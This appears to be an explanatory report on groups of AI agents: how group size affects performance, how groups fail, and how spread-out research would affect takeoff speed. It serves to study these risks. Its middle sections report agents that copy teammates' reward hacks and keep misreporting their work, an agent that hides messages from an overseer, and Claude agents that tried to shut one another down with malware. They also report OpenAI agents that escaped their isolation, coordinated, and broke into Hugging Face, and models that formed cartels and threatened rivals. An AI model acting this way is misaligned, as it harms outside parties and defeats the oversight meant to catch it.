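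Averaged over all tasks and types of group, the groups did 0.3% worse than lone agents. They tended to do worse when a lone agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time, probably because there was less room to improve and coordination still took as much effort. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, date from 2025. Better models pass 45% on more tasks, which makes groups less useful for those tasks, but people will also give the models harder ones.

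Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that independent groups amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for groups with an orchestrator to check the work. These figures estimate how much extra computing went into failures of coordination, not how many more answers were wrong. The groups failed tasks at only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of a lone agent. After the researchers controlled for other measures of coordination, error amplification was no longer a statistically significant predictor of performance.

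Their formula for predicting performance explains only about 37% of the variation in results not used to fit it, and a much simpler version with just the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The formula is better at choosing how to organise the work, picking the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for random choice.

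### What happens when the group can spend more

People often use groups of agents to apply more computing to a problem. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites a research tool from Anthropic in which several agents outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on the company's own test. The group used 3.75 times as many *tokens*, the fragments of words that models read and write. Models struggle to keep track of very long records of their own work, so several agents with shorter records can use more tokens productively than one agent can.

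Splitting up the work isn't always the best use of tokens. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) tested this on competitive programming problems. With 160,000 tokens, a model that repeatedly checked and revised one solution scored about 0.49, while separate attempts reached about 0.45. But revision eventually stopped helping, and the best results came from running several lines of revision in parallel.

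Larger groups of agents also need more coordination. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and 32 agents form 496. Wu, Liang and Hu (2026), in *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, had between 1 and 32 agents build web applications. Tokens per agent were lowest with about eight agents, but total tokens rose with each increase in group size. We can't infer from token use which group size produced the best software.

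*AIRA_2* (2026), a study of agents that do AI research, uses a formula for how performance *P*, on a scale from 0 to 100, depends on the number of agents *N* and the time *t* they have:

*P* = 100*g* / (*g* + 1), where *g* = *α* log(*γt* + 1) log(*βN* + 1)

The constants *α*, *β* and *γ* come from fitting the formula to data. The effects of time and the number of agents multiply, so a large group with almost no time achieves almost nothing. Because of the logarithms, going from 100 agents to 1,000 adds about as much to *g* as going from 10 to 100. The researchers chose a formula with diminishing returns, so it can't show whether returns must diminish.

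### Ten teams of ten, or one team of a hundred?

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a group can do more than its members. The agents attempted 12 difficult tasks, from speeding up computer chips' software to writing formal proofs. A program could score every attempt, and only the best one counted. Most of the agents ran on a fairly small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours each. Some worked alone, while others worked in teams of ten that shared a forum and had no manager or assigned roles.

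On eight of the 12 tasks, an average team of ten beat the best of ten agents working alone. Both groups used the same number of agents for the same time, so the difference must come from what the agents shared. On a task that involved classifying the points of a network, the average team scored 79.0 and the best lone agent scored 69.1. Doubling a lone agent's time from six hours to 12 raised its average score only from 52.0 to 52.7, while a team of two working for six hours gained 5.4 points.

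Wang and colleagues found that a team of 100 agents did worse than a team of 64 on all four tasks where they tried it. On those tasks, the best of ten separate teams of ten scored 8% to 30% higher than the team of 100. On two of them, the team of 100 also lost to the best of 100 lone agents. Ten teams of ten beat 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. On a formal proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0.

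A simple model accounts for much of this. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* independent attempts is

*μ* + *σa*<sub>*N*</sub>

where *a*<sub>*N*</sub> is the expected maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is about 1.5 for ten attempts and 2.5 for 100, so ninety further attempts add only one standard deviation. In the network task, lone agents had a mean of 52.1 and a standard deviation of 11.8, which predicts a best score of about 82 from 100 of them. Teams of ten had a mean of 79.0 and a standard deviation of 8.5, which predicts about 92 from ten teams. Working together raises the mean, and having several teams gives the group several chances to get lucky. One huge team has only one chance. The model is rough, and for three of the 12 tasks it wrongly predicts which side will win.

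Teams with a manager did worse than teams without one, whereas Kim, Gu and colleagues found that an orchestrator helped with financial analysis. The scoring program may explain the difference, because a manager has less to contribute when every agent can check its own work automatically.

Wang and colleagues also provide some evidence that many cheap agents can compete with an expensive one. For the same money, teams running on the small model beat five agents running on GPT-5.6-sol, a frontier model, on four of eight tasks. But the cheap agents were identical generalists whose advantage came from numbers and shared discoveries, not from the complementary skills that patchwork AGI relies on.

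### Ten thousand agents on one problem

OpenAI's mathematics run of September 2026 was a hundred times larger. It concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can develop a *singularity*, a point where its speed grows without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a group of about 10,000 agents proved that a singularity can form when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. The proof took about 88 hours. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that a computer then checked the proof in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs.

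OpenAI's staff organised part of this work. They asked some groups to prove that flows stay smooth and others to disprove it, and encouraged them to try different approaches. A smaller group of nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on a related problem, the Euler equations, which leave out the fluid's viscosity. When that group succeeded, the staff moved more agents to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. They later used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on. The arrangement that worked best for Wang and colleagues also had separate teams exploring different paths, but OpenAI's teams exchanged ideas as well, and the successful one was very large.

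The agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens. If the final 10,000 agents sent all the messages, each sent about 270, or roughly three an hour. Ten thousand agents can form almost 50 million pairs, so most pairs probably never exchanged a direct message. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) estimates that the tokens for all the problems OpenAI attempted would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would have cost about $6.5 million.

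It is hard to tell how much the size of the group mattered, because the agents also ran on a new model that was considerably more capable than GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI replaced it with an even better version during the run. Not every result of this kind requires a large group. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had already solved a different version of the Euler problem with extensive help from AI models, although it took them almost a year.

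The run nearly meets one of the two requirements for patchwork AGI, since the group solved a problem that no single agent is known to have solved. The other requirement is success across many kinds of mental work, and this run covered only one field, in which a computer can check the answer. The group was also not a patchwork, because its members were copies of one general model. A fairer test of how much the larger number of agents helped would give 100 agents the same total running time, which would take them about a year, but OpenAI reports no such comparison.

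## When a group of AI systems behaves worse than its members

Developers usually test each AI agent's conduct separately. These tests can miss abilities and misconduct that appear only in groups, so agents that behave well when tested alone may still behave badly together. One example is enough to prove this, but it would not show that groups usually behave worse than their members.

### Ten loyal agents

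Suppose ten people each own an AI agent that serves its owner faithfully. Each agent can take an action that gives its owner 3 points but takes 1 point from each of the ten owners, including its own. Acting leaves an agent's owner 2 points better off, whatever the other nine agents do. So every agent acts, and each owner gains 3 points and loses 10, for a net loss of 7. If no agent had acted, no owner would have lost anything.

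No agent has malfunctioned or disobeyed. An agent that held back while the others acted would serve its owner worse, leaving them at −9. Testing an agent alone wouldn't reveal the problem, because it would earn its owner 2 and harm nobody else. Even in a test with two agents, each owner would gain 3 and lose 2, ending 1 ahead.

In general, if an action earns *b* for one owner and costs *c* to each of *n* owners, a loyal agent acts whenever *b* > *c*. If all *n* agents act, every owner loses when *b* < *nc*. With these numbers, the owners start to lose when the fourth agent arrives, even if the first three behave exactly as before.

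An agent that cared equally about all ten owners would not take the action, since it causes them a total loss of 10 for a gain of only 3. But its owner would do better with a less scrupulous agent. The owners could also agree to forbid the action. This would leave each of them 7 better off, though each could still gain 2 by secretly breaking the agreement.

Economists call this a social dilemma. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) gives an everyday example, in which an AI assistant reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can decide later. It also describes a 2024 test in which groups of language models shared a fishery, a pasture or a limit on pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time. Newer models may be better at restraint, but they would face the same incentives.

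### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of groups by whether the agents share a goal and whether people want them to cooperate.

*Miscoordination* occurs when agents have the same goal but fail to work together. In one experiment, two driving models had to make way for emergency vehicles. One had been trained to pull over to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. Both rules are good ones, but the models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

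*Conflict*, in their broad sense, occurs when agents with different goals reach an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them and worse for none. The ten loyal agents are in conflict by this definition, although none attacks another. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a more hostile case, an experiment in which Anthropic put several Claude agents to work on the same code with slightly different goals, such as converting it to different programming languages. The agents tried to shut one another down, and some resorted to self-replicating malware.

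*Collusion* is cooperation between agents that people want to keep apart. Price-fixing is the classic example. Collusion also matters for safety because many plans for controlling AI rely on one system to check another. In a 2024 study cited by Hammond and colleagues, researchers asked GPT-4 to hide messages in ordinary text, and it got them past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time.

More capable agents should miscoordinate less, since they can communicate better. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because agents with aims that people don't want will pursue them more effectively. Hammond and colleagues also list seven factors that can contribute to these failures:

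| Risk factor | How it can cause harm |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | Some agents know things that others don't, which leads to deception or failed bargains |
| Network effects | A small change in the agents, or in who is connected to whom, greatly changes what the group does |
| Selection pressures | Training or competition for users favours agents with undesirable traits |
| Destabilising dynamics | Agents keep adapting to one another, as when two pricing programs on Amazon both ended up asking $24 million for a biology textbook |
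| Commitment and trust | Agents that can't make believable promises miss bargains that would help everyone |
| Emergent agency | A group has goals or abilities that none of its members has |
| Multi-agent security | Groups of agents give attackers new methods and new targets |

A spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 combined several of these. The hackers used Claude to divide the work into harmless-looking pieces, then gave them to separate Claude agents. The agents' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring both failed because the harm was visible only when the pieces were seen together. Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, concludes from this that safety often fails to carry over from agents to groups. Anderson also cites a proof that agents which each accept correction by people can form a group that doesn't, and a study by Shen and colleagues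 in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model acting alone.

### How cheating spreads

Bad conduct can also spread from one agent to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 experiments on six frontier models, registering the design and predictions of each in advance. *Reward hacking* means exploiting a flaw in an automated check to pass it without doing the task. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked.

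Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not allowed to tailor their code to the tests and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. They could act honestly by submitting correct code or reporting the faulty test. An agent cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass that test.

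When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then placed agents in teams of four or 16 that shared a record of everyone's work. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% cheated. Vaid found that the increase came from one sentence in the teams' instructions, not from teamwork. The sentence said that the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents that read it cheated in 30 of 68 cases, compared with 4 of 68 for team members that didn't read it.

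The contents of the record mattered much more. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Agents may have treated acceptance as permission. Many gave the acceptance as their reason, and cheating fell from 96% to 68% when a line was added stating that an audit had reversed it. They may also have been copying a method that worked, since the cheat passed and correct code never did. That would help explain why rejecting cheats offered so little protection. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated.

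The effect could outlast the first task. Some agents continued in the same conversation to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, so replacing the agent removed most of the difference.

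Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest work. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

The planted cheater cannot account for most of the early cheating. It had only six neighbours, so at most 3% of the 191 unplanted agents in each network could have seen its code in the first round. Frustration, or something that works like it, may be one cause of the rest. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty. The spread also depends heavily on the task, since none of the unplanted agents cheated on the networks' other problem.

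Warnings worked best before the system had accepted a cheat. When the cheat was unlabelled in the record, 20% of agents cheated after an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat. When it was already recorded as accepted, 82% did. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two warnings. In the networks, warnings held cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

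One model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. When it was shown a teammate's accepted cheat, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. The other five frontier models came from OpenAI, but these results don't establish a difference between Anthropic and OpenAI. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, so we don't know how often a first cheat appears in ordinary work or whether other kinds of misconduct spread in the same way. But first cheats can matter even if each agent rarely cheats unprompted. If each agent has a 7% chance of doing so, and their choices are independent, the chance that at least one agent cheats is 52% in a team of ten and 97% in a team of 50. Once an automated check accepts that cheat and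 the whole team can read it, how honest the average agent is when working alone is a poor guide to how the team will behave.

In many of Vaid's experiments, the agents had no live teammates, only a record that Vaid had prepared. A developer can therefore find some group misconduct by testing one agent at a time, as long as somebody guesses what a group would show it. This suggests that *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), a review of existing safety tests, goes slightly too far in holding that single-agent tests cannot predict group dynamics. However, it would have been hard to guess what OpenAI's agents showed one another in July 2026.

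### The Hugging Face incident

That month, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. An agent taking the test receives a program with a known flaw and tries to exploit it. This turned out to be impossible for an estimated 30% to 40% of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to exchange messages. Hundreds went on to break into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets.

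OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

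The board began when one agent concluded its task was impossible and left a request for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were posting. Their main aim was to deceive the automated scoring of their tasks, but they misunderstood it, so this work did not improve their scores. They attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scoring worked.

The agents divided the labour among themselves. One with a large remaining budget became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board. Nine of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random had received work that traced back to the coordinator. During the attack, other agents took charge and assigned their peers to particular parts of it. The agents also invented personal mailboxes, rules for pausing or vetoing an action, and digital signatures to prevent impersonation. These conventions didn't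 always work. One agent announced a risky step, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody answered.

Some agents risked their own tasks by running experiments that were likely to ruin their runs but would give the others useful information. The coordinator appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and sometimes put heavy pressure on them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. Many volunteers believed that they had already spoiled their chances of a passing score, so the sacrifice was often smaller than it sounds. But other agents shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues saw little sign of free-riding.

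The ten loyal agents harm the group by serving their owners. OpenAI's agents did nearly the opposite, neglecting their assigned tasks to serve the group. Training agents to be more cooperative would help with the first problem but could make the second worse.

The agents knew that they were exceeding their instructions. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack accelerated, more than 90% joined in. The investigators found one that refused outright and between three and six that considered alerting a human, but none that tried to. But the group occasionally restrained its members. When one agent proposed emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, another vetoed the idea as social engineering, and the first dropped it.

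The investigation had serious limits. It lasted six days, concentrated on one week of activity, and did not cover how the behaviour had arisen in training. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words long, and had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Sol made errors that they were slow to catch, and they could not rule out that it misled them. Wijk and colleagues also disclose that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions.

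The incident doesn't clearly show well-behaved agents forming a badly behaved group, because, as Anderson points out, agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Nobody ran the same agents without a board, so there is no direct measure of how much worse the group made them behave. There is better evidence that the group made them more capable. Wijk and colleagues judge that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached some of the group's milestones alone.

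### Unruly swarms or badly trained agents?

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that aligning models one at a time, which means training each to act on human values, will not be enough. They define *unruly swarms* as populations of agents whose interactions produce behaviour that cannot be predicted from the alignment of each agent. They expect such swarms because a group of aligned agents may not itself be aligned, and because no real environment will contain only aligned agents.

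Bariach and Law illustrate the second reason with a hundred fishing boats that receive a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, but the other ten keep going and come home with a full catch, so fewer boats may turn back the next time. Among people, reputation, norms and law help make restraint worthwhile, and Bariach and Law think agents don't have these yet. They want as much investment in the conditions under which agents interact as in training individual models.

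The parable assumes that the cautious boats lose out commercially. If harbour authorities fined the other ten, or buyers refused their fish, turning back would be the better business decision. The Hugging Face incident also complicates the idea that agents lack a social fabric. Within days, OpenAI's agents had developed norms, reputations and a way to prove who they were, but no norm strong enough to protect people outside the group.

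Critics of this view reply that the fault lay in how the individual models were trained, and much of the evidence for that comes from OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that was told to recreate a piece of software. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high reward. Over a training run that contributed to the main model, agents tried more often to probe the surrounding systems and sent each other more unauthorised messages. OpenAI believes the messages began as a generalisation from training in which agents were supposed to work together. According to OpenAI's technical report, as quoted by CyberScoop, the company had trained the model to advance "persistence and multiagent collaboration". An agent with those habits might be expected to do roughly what these agents did if it couldn't complete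 its task and had a way to contact other agents.

Claude Opus 5.5 resisted every cheat that Vaid showed it. Anderson describes Claude models that Anthropic had trained on business tasks and on resisting hostile agents. In a simulated market, these models lied, threatened rivals and formed cartels. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left that training out of a later model.

Training does seem to explain why OpenAI's agents were so ready to cheat and to follow one another, but the group still mattered. OpenAI identified four patterns behind the incident: reward hacking, persistence on seemingly impossible tasks, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The last two require more than one agent, so a developer who tests agents separately will not see them. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible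 tasks, persistent models and messages from peers. If it took all three, then better training, a working barrier between the agents, or a test without impossible tasks might have prevented the attack. The setting clearly matters, since OpenAI later found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions.

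Calling such incidents "rare" may be too reassuring. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across separate test runs. This incident was less serious than the earlier one, but it involved a different company's model. Anderson suspects that Anthropic uses similar training for teams of agents. If so, the two incidents may share a cause that developers can fix, though only by changing the training that makes agents useful in teams.

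Better training of this kind would not solve the ten loyal agents' problem. They don't cheat, copy one another or disobey, and each does what its developer and owner want. Training could solve the problem only by making each agent give weight to the other nine owners' interests, and owners who are free to choose would then have a reason to pick a different agent.

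## How fast AI progress would be if it is spread over many systems

AI companies now use large numbers of agents in their own research, so AI systems help build their successors. In the single-system account, this feedback loop puts one project far ahead of all the others. If many developers have such agents, the loop still operates, but its strength depends on how they divide the research and how much they learn from one another.

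### Faster AI and a faster-changing world

Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, points out that takeoff speed measures how fast AI systems become more intelligent, not the upheaval that the word "explosion" suggests. Sarma even expects a takeoff of minutes or days to disrupt the world less than one that lasts years, provided that the systems have human values and keep them, because more intelligent systems would act with more information and skill. This argument applies better to one system than to many, because ten agents that are each loyal to a different owner can still do harm together, however intelligent each one is.

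The world can also change a great deal even if the best AI stops improving. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task by a factor of at least four each year. At that rate, a job that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then afford work that only a few companies can afford now.

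In the essay *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano defined takeoff speed by its effect on world output. He called a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The world economy grows by about 3% a year, which doubles output in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be the fastest growth of the world economy in history. Christiano expected a slow takeoff because somebody will probably build a slightly worse AI before anybody builds an extremely powerful one, and people will already be using the worse one throughout the economy.

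World output is easier to measure than intelligence, but it can lag far behind AI's abilities. If companies kept their best systems for internal research, or regulators delayed their use, AI could pass human ability years before the effect appeared in output. A sudden release might then double output within a year, and the takeoff would count as fast under Christiano's definition even if ability had risen steadily for a decade.

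### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who would grow

Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about takeoff in a series of blog posts in 2008. Yudkowsky thought one project could go from modest ability to superintelligence in weeks or less. He compared this to the first nuclear reactor, where the chain reaction died out until each fission caused, on average, slightly more than one more fission. An AI that redesigned itself might cross a similar threshold, after which each improvement would lead to more than one further improvement. He thought rivals would gain little from these improvements, because parts of one AI's mind would be hard to transfer to another with a different design.

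Hanson replied that ability comes mostly from a huge number of separate pieces of knowledge, more than any single project could produce on its own. Projects would do better by trading and copying what others had found. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster without one small group leaving everyone else behind.

In *Economics of the Singularity* (2008), Hanson suggested that after the next jump in economic growth rates, the economy could double every week to every month. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether this growth would be local to one project or shared among many.

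AI developments since then give both views some support. Frontier models learn from text that billions of people wrote, cost far more than a small team could afford, and have rivals with similar abilities within months, which is closer to Hanson's picture. But one general method of training has produced models that write, program and prove theorems, which counts against the view that ability has to accumulate piece by piece. Projects also copy one another's discoveries, rather than trading parts of minds as Hanson imagined. *Spillover* is the share of one developer's progress that others obtain.

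### What dividing the research does to growth

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) adapts a standard economic model of innovation to AI. Its central quantity is software efficiency, *A*, which doubles when developers find a way to train an equally capable model with half the computing. By one measure, the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

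In a simple version of the model, *A* grows at the rate

*g* = *θ* · *L*<sup>*λ*</sup> · *A*<sup>−*β*</sup>

Here *L* is research effort and *θ* is a constant. The exponent *λ* measures how much extra effort helps. With *λ* = 0.5, four times the effort only doubles the speed of progress, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent *β* measures how quickly research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. If *β* is positive and research effort stays the same, growth slows. In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has usually required more and more researchers.

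Now suppose that AI does all the research, on a fixed amount of computing power *C*. More efficient software lets the same computers do more research, so *L* = *C* · *A*. Putting this into the formula gives

*g* = *θ* · *C*<sup>*λ*</sup> · *A*<sup>*λ*−*β*</sup>

Growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*, holds steady if they are equal, and slows if *λ* is smaller. If *λ* is 0.5, *β* is 0.3, and the first doubling of efficiency takes 12 months, each later doubling takes about 13% less time than the one before it, and the eleventh takes three months. If *β* is 0.7 instead, the eleventh takes four years. AI does all the research in both cases, so full automation is not enough for an intelligence explosion. An explosion also depends on how fast the research gets harder, although Good thought one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

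If four laboratories split the same computing power equally and share nothing, each has a quarter of the research effort. With *λ* = 0.5, each starts at half the speed of a single pooled project, so the first doubling takes 24 months instead of 12, and the eleventh takes six instead of three. But the exponent on *A* is still *λ* − *β*, so the condition for acceleration is the same as before, and dividing the research delays an explosion without preventing it.

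Spillover reduces the delay. Suppose that each of *n* laboratories benefits from its own effort and from a share *s* of everyone else's. Then

speed of each laboratory / speed of the pooled project = ((1 + (*n* − 1)*s*) / *n*)<sup>*λ*</sup>

With full spillover (*s* = 1), the four laboratories advance as fast as the pooled project, and with half spillover they advance at 79% of its speed. A hundred laboratories that share nothing advance at 10% of the pooled speed, but half spillover raises this to 71%, and adding more laboratories hardly lowers it. A very fragmented industry could therefore advance almost as fast as a single giant project, as long as laboratories copy each other's advances about as quickly as they make new ones.

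The formula overestimates the progress of a divided industry in one respect, because it assumes that the laboratories' work is interchangeable. A laboratory with a quarter of the computers can't run an experiment that needs half of them. Even full spillover doesn't help if no laboratory has enough computers to make the discovery.

In another respect, the formula may underrate a network. Suppose two laboratories make different kinds of discovery, each useful to the other. A laboratory's output of new discoveries rises by 0.7% when its own efficiency rises by 1%, and by a further 0.5% when the other laboratory's efficiency rises by 1%. Growth accelerates only if output rises by more than 1% for each 1% gain in efficiency, since otherwise new discoveries shrink relative to what the laboratories already have. At 0.7%, neither laboratory would accelerate alone. If they share their discoveries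 and advance together, the figure is 1.2%, and both accelerate. The feedback would then be a property of the network rather than of either laboratory, much as general ability is in a patchwork AGI.

### Different ways for AI to improve AI

Research on better algorithms is only one way AI can improve itself. Genewein and colleagues distinguish three kinds of improvement, by analogy with human history. *Genetic* improvement changes the design of the AI, including its code and its chips. *Memetic* improvement works through what AI systems produce, such as proofs, software tools and records of their reasoning. Other systems can use these directly or learn from them in training, as AlphaZero became superhuman at chess by learning from its own games. *Cooperative* improvement comes from the division of labour. Specialists use fewer resources for the same work, and the group can use what they save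 to add members and specialise further.

For humans, the memetic and cooperative routes have mattered most in recent history, because genes change slowly. The genetic route may matter much more for AI, because developers can redesign a system in months. It is also the easiest of the three for one company to keep to itself, since a proof or a tool helps anybody who can read or use it, and a division of labour needs many participants. It is uncertain how much cooperative improvement will contribute, given how little current agents specialise.

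In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, published by the research group Forethought, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) sort the feedback by whether AI improves software, chip technology or chip production. Software improvements alone would drive a *software intelligence explosion*. An *AI-technology explosion* would add better chips, and a *full-stack explosion* would also add the capacity to make more of them. The two broader types would probably start more gradually, but Davidson and colleagues think they could become very fast and could happen even if software progress stalled.

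The growth model helps explain this, because better chips and more factories increase *C*. Suppose that every 1% gain in software efficiency leads to 0.5% more computing power, perhaps because more capable AI earns money that pays for chips. Progress then accelerates if 1.5*λ* > *β*. With *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.7, software progress alone would slow down, but software and hardware progress together would barely accelerate.

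Davidson and colleagues expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one country or company, and a full-stack explosion to spread it across many countries and industries. A company can improve software inside its own data centres, but to make chips it needs mines, factories and power stations that others own. If software feedback is weak, fast progress would depend on many suppliers, which is closer to the many-system account.

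### Slow growth and sudden jumps in a network

A network of agents can also become more capable without the agents themselves improving. Tomašev and colleagues expect this to depend heavily on how much it costs to connect agents to one another and to existing businesses. When companies adopted electricity and computers, they first had to reorganise, and measured productivity dipped before it rose. High costs would keep networks of agents sparse for years. If common standards brought the costs close to zero, the networks might grow very quickly, perhaps faster than anyone could build safeguards.

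A better orchestrator could suddenly improve a network's performance, even if the network stayed the same size. Suppose that a task needs five specialists in turn, and that each does its part perfectly if the orchestrator chooses the right one. An orchestrator that chooses correctly 60% of the time completes about 8% of such tasks (0.6⁵), while one that chooses correctly 95% of the time completes about 77% (0.95⁵). With the better orchestrator, the network would complete almost ten times as many of these tasks, but tests of the individual agents would show no change.

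Such a jump happens once, because an orchestrator's accuracy in making choices cannot exceed 100%. It speeds up later growth only if the network uses its new ability to improve AI and the condition for acceleration holds. In the example with *λ* = 0.5 and *β* = 0.3, a tenfold jump in efficiency would raise the growth rate by about 58%. With *β* = 0.7, the same jump would make the network far more capable, but growth from then on would be 37% slower because the network would already have made the easier discoveries.

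### Reasons the feedback might run out

In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that growth of this kind could last long enough to produce superintelligence. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, and that a process with many parts can only go as fast as the part that is hardest to speed up. He also points to fields in which exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. If each doubling of efficiency adds the same amount of ability, efficiency has to grow faster than exponentially for ability to accelerate.

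Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption, but they are less worried about ideas becoming harder to find. Keeping up the pace of progress in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s, and training that many people took decades. If software, chips and investment together keep multiplying effective computing power by ten each year, it would take only a little over a year to be able to run 18 times as many artificial researchers of the same ability. This is a good reply to the claim that research will soon run short of researchers, but it doesn't apply to experiments, which need their own computing power and sometimes have to happen in the physical world.

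Economists have not settled how far research labour can replace computing power for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. In their baseline model, a laboratory can make up for scarce computing power with more research labour, which would make a software explosion possible. In their other model, useful experiments have to grow with the size of the largest AI systems, and labour is a very poor substitute for computing power. Which model applies depends on whether discoveries made on small AI systems hold for large ones.

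Other kinds of work can also slow research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considers how faster coding could affect Anthropic if the rest of the research process were a strict bottleneck. If researchers spend half their time on work that AI can't speed up, even instant coding would at most double their output. Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions, and researchers might find new uses for easily produced code that replace some of the other work.

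In physical research, the slowest step is often waiting for a result. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulated an AI researcher that repeatedly chooses a hypothesis and tests it. In the simulation, intelligence improves the choice but does not shorten the test. A researcher that picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time can therefore advance at most nine times faster than one that picks it 10% of the time and otherwise guesses. Even a researcher that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time in a physical field, compared with 9.4 in a digital one.

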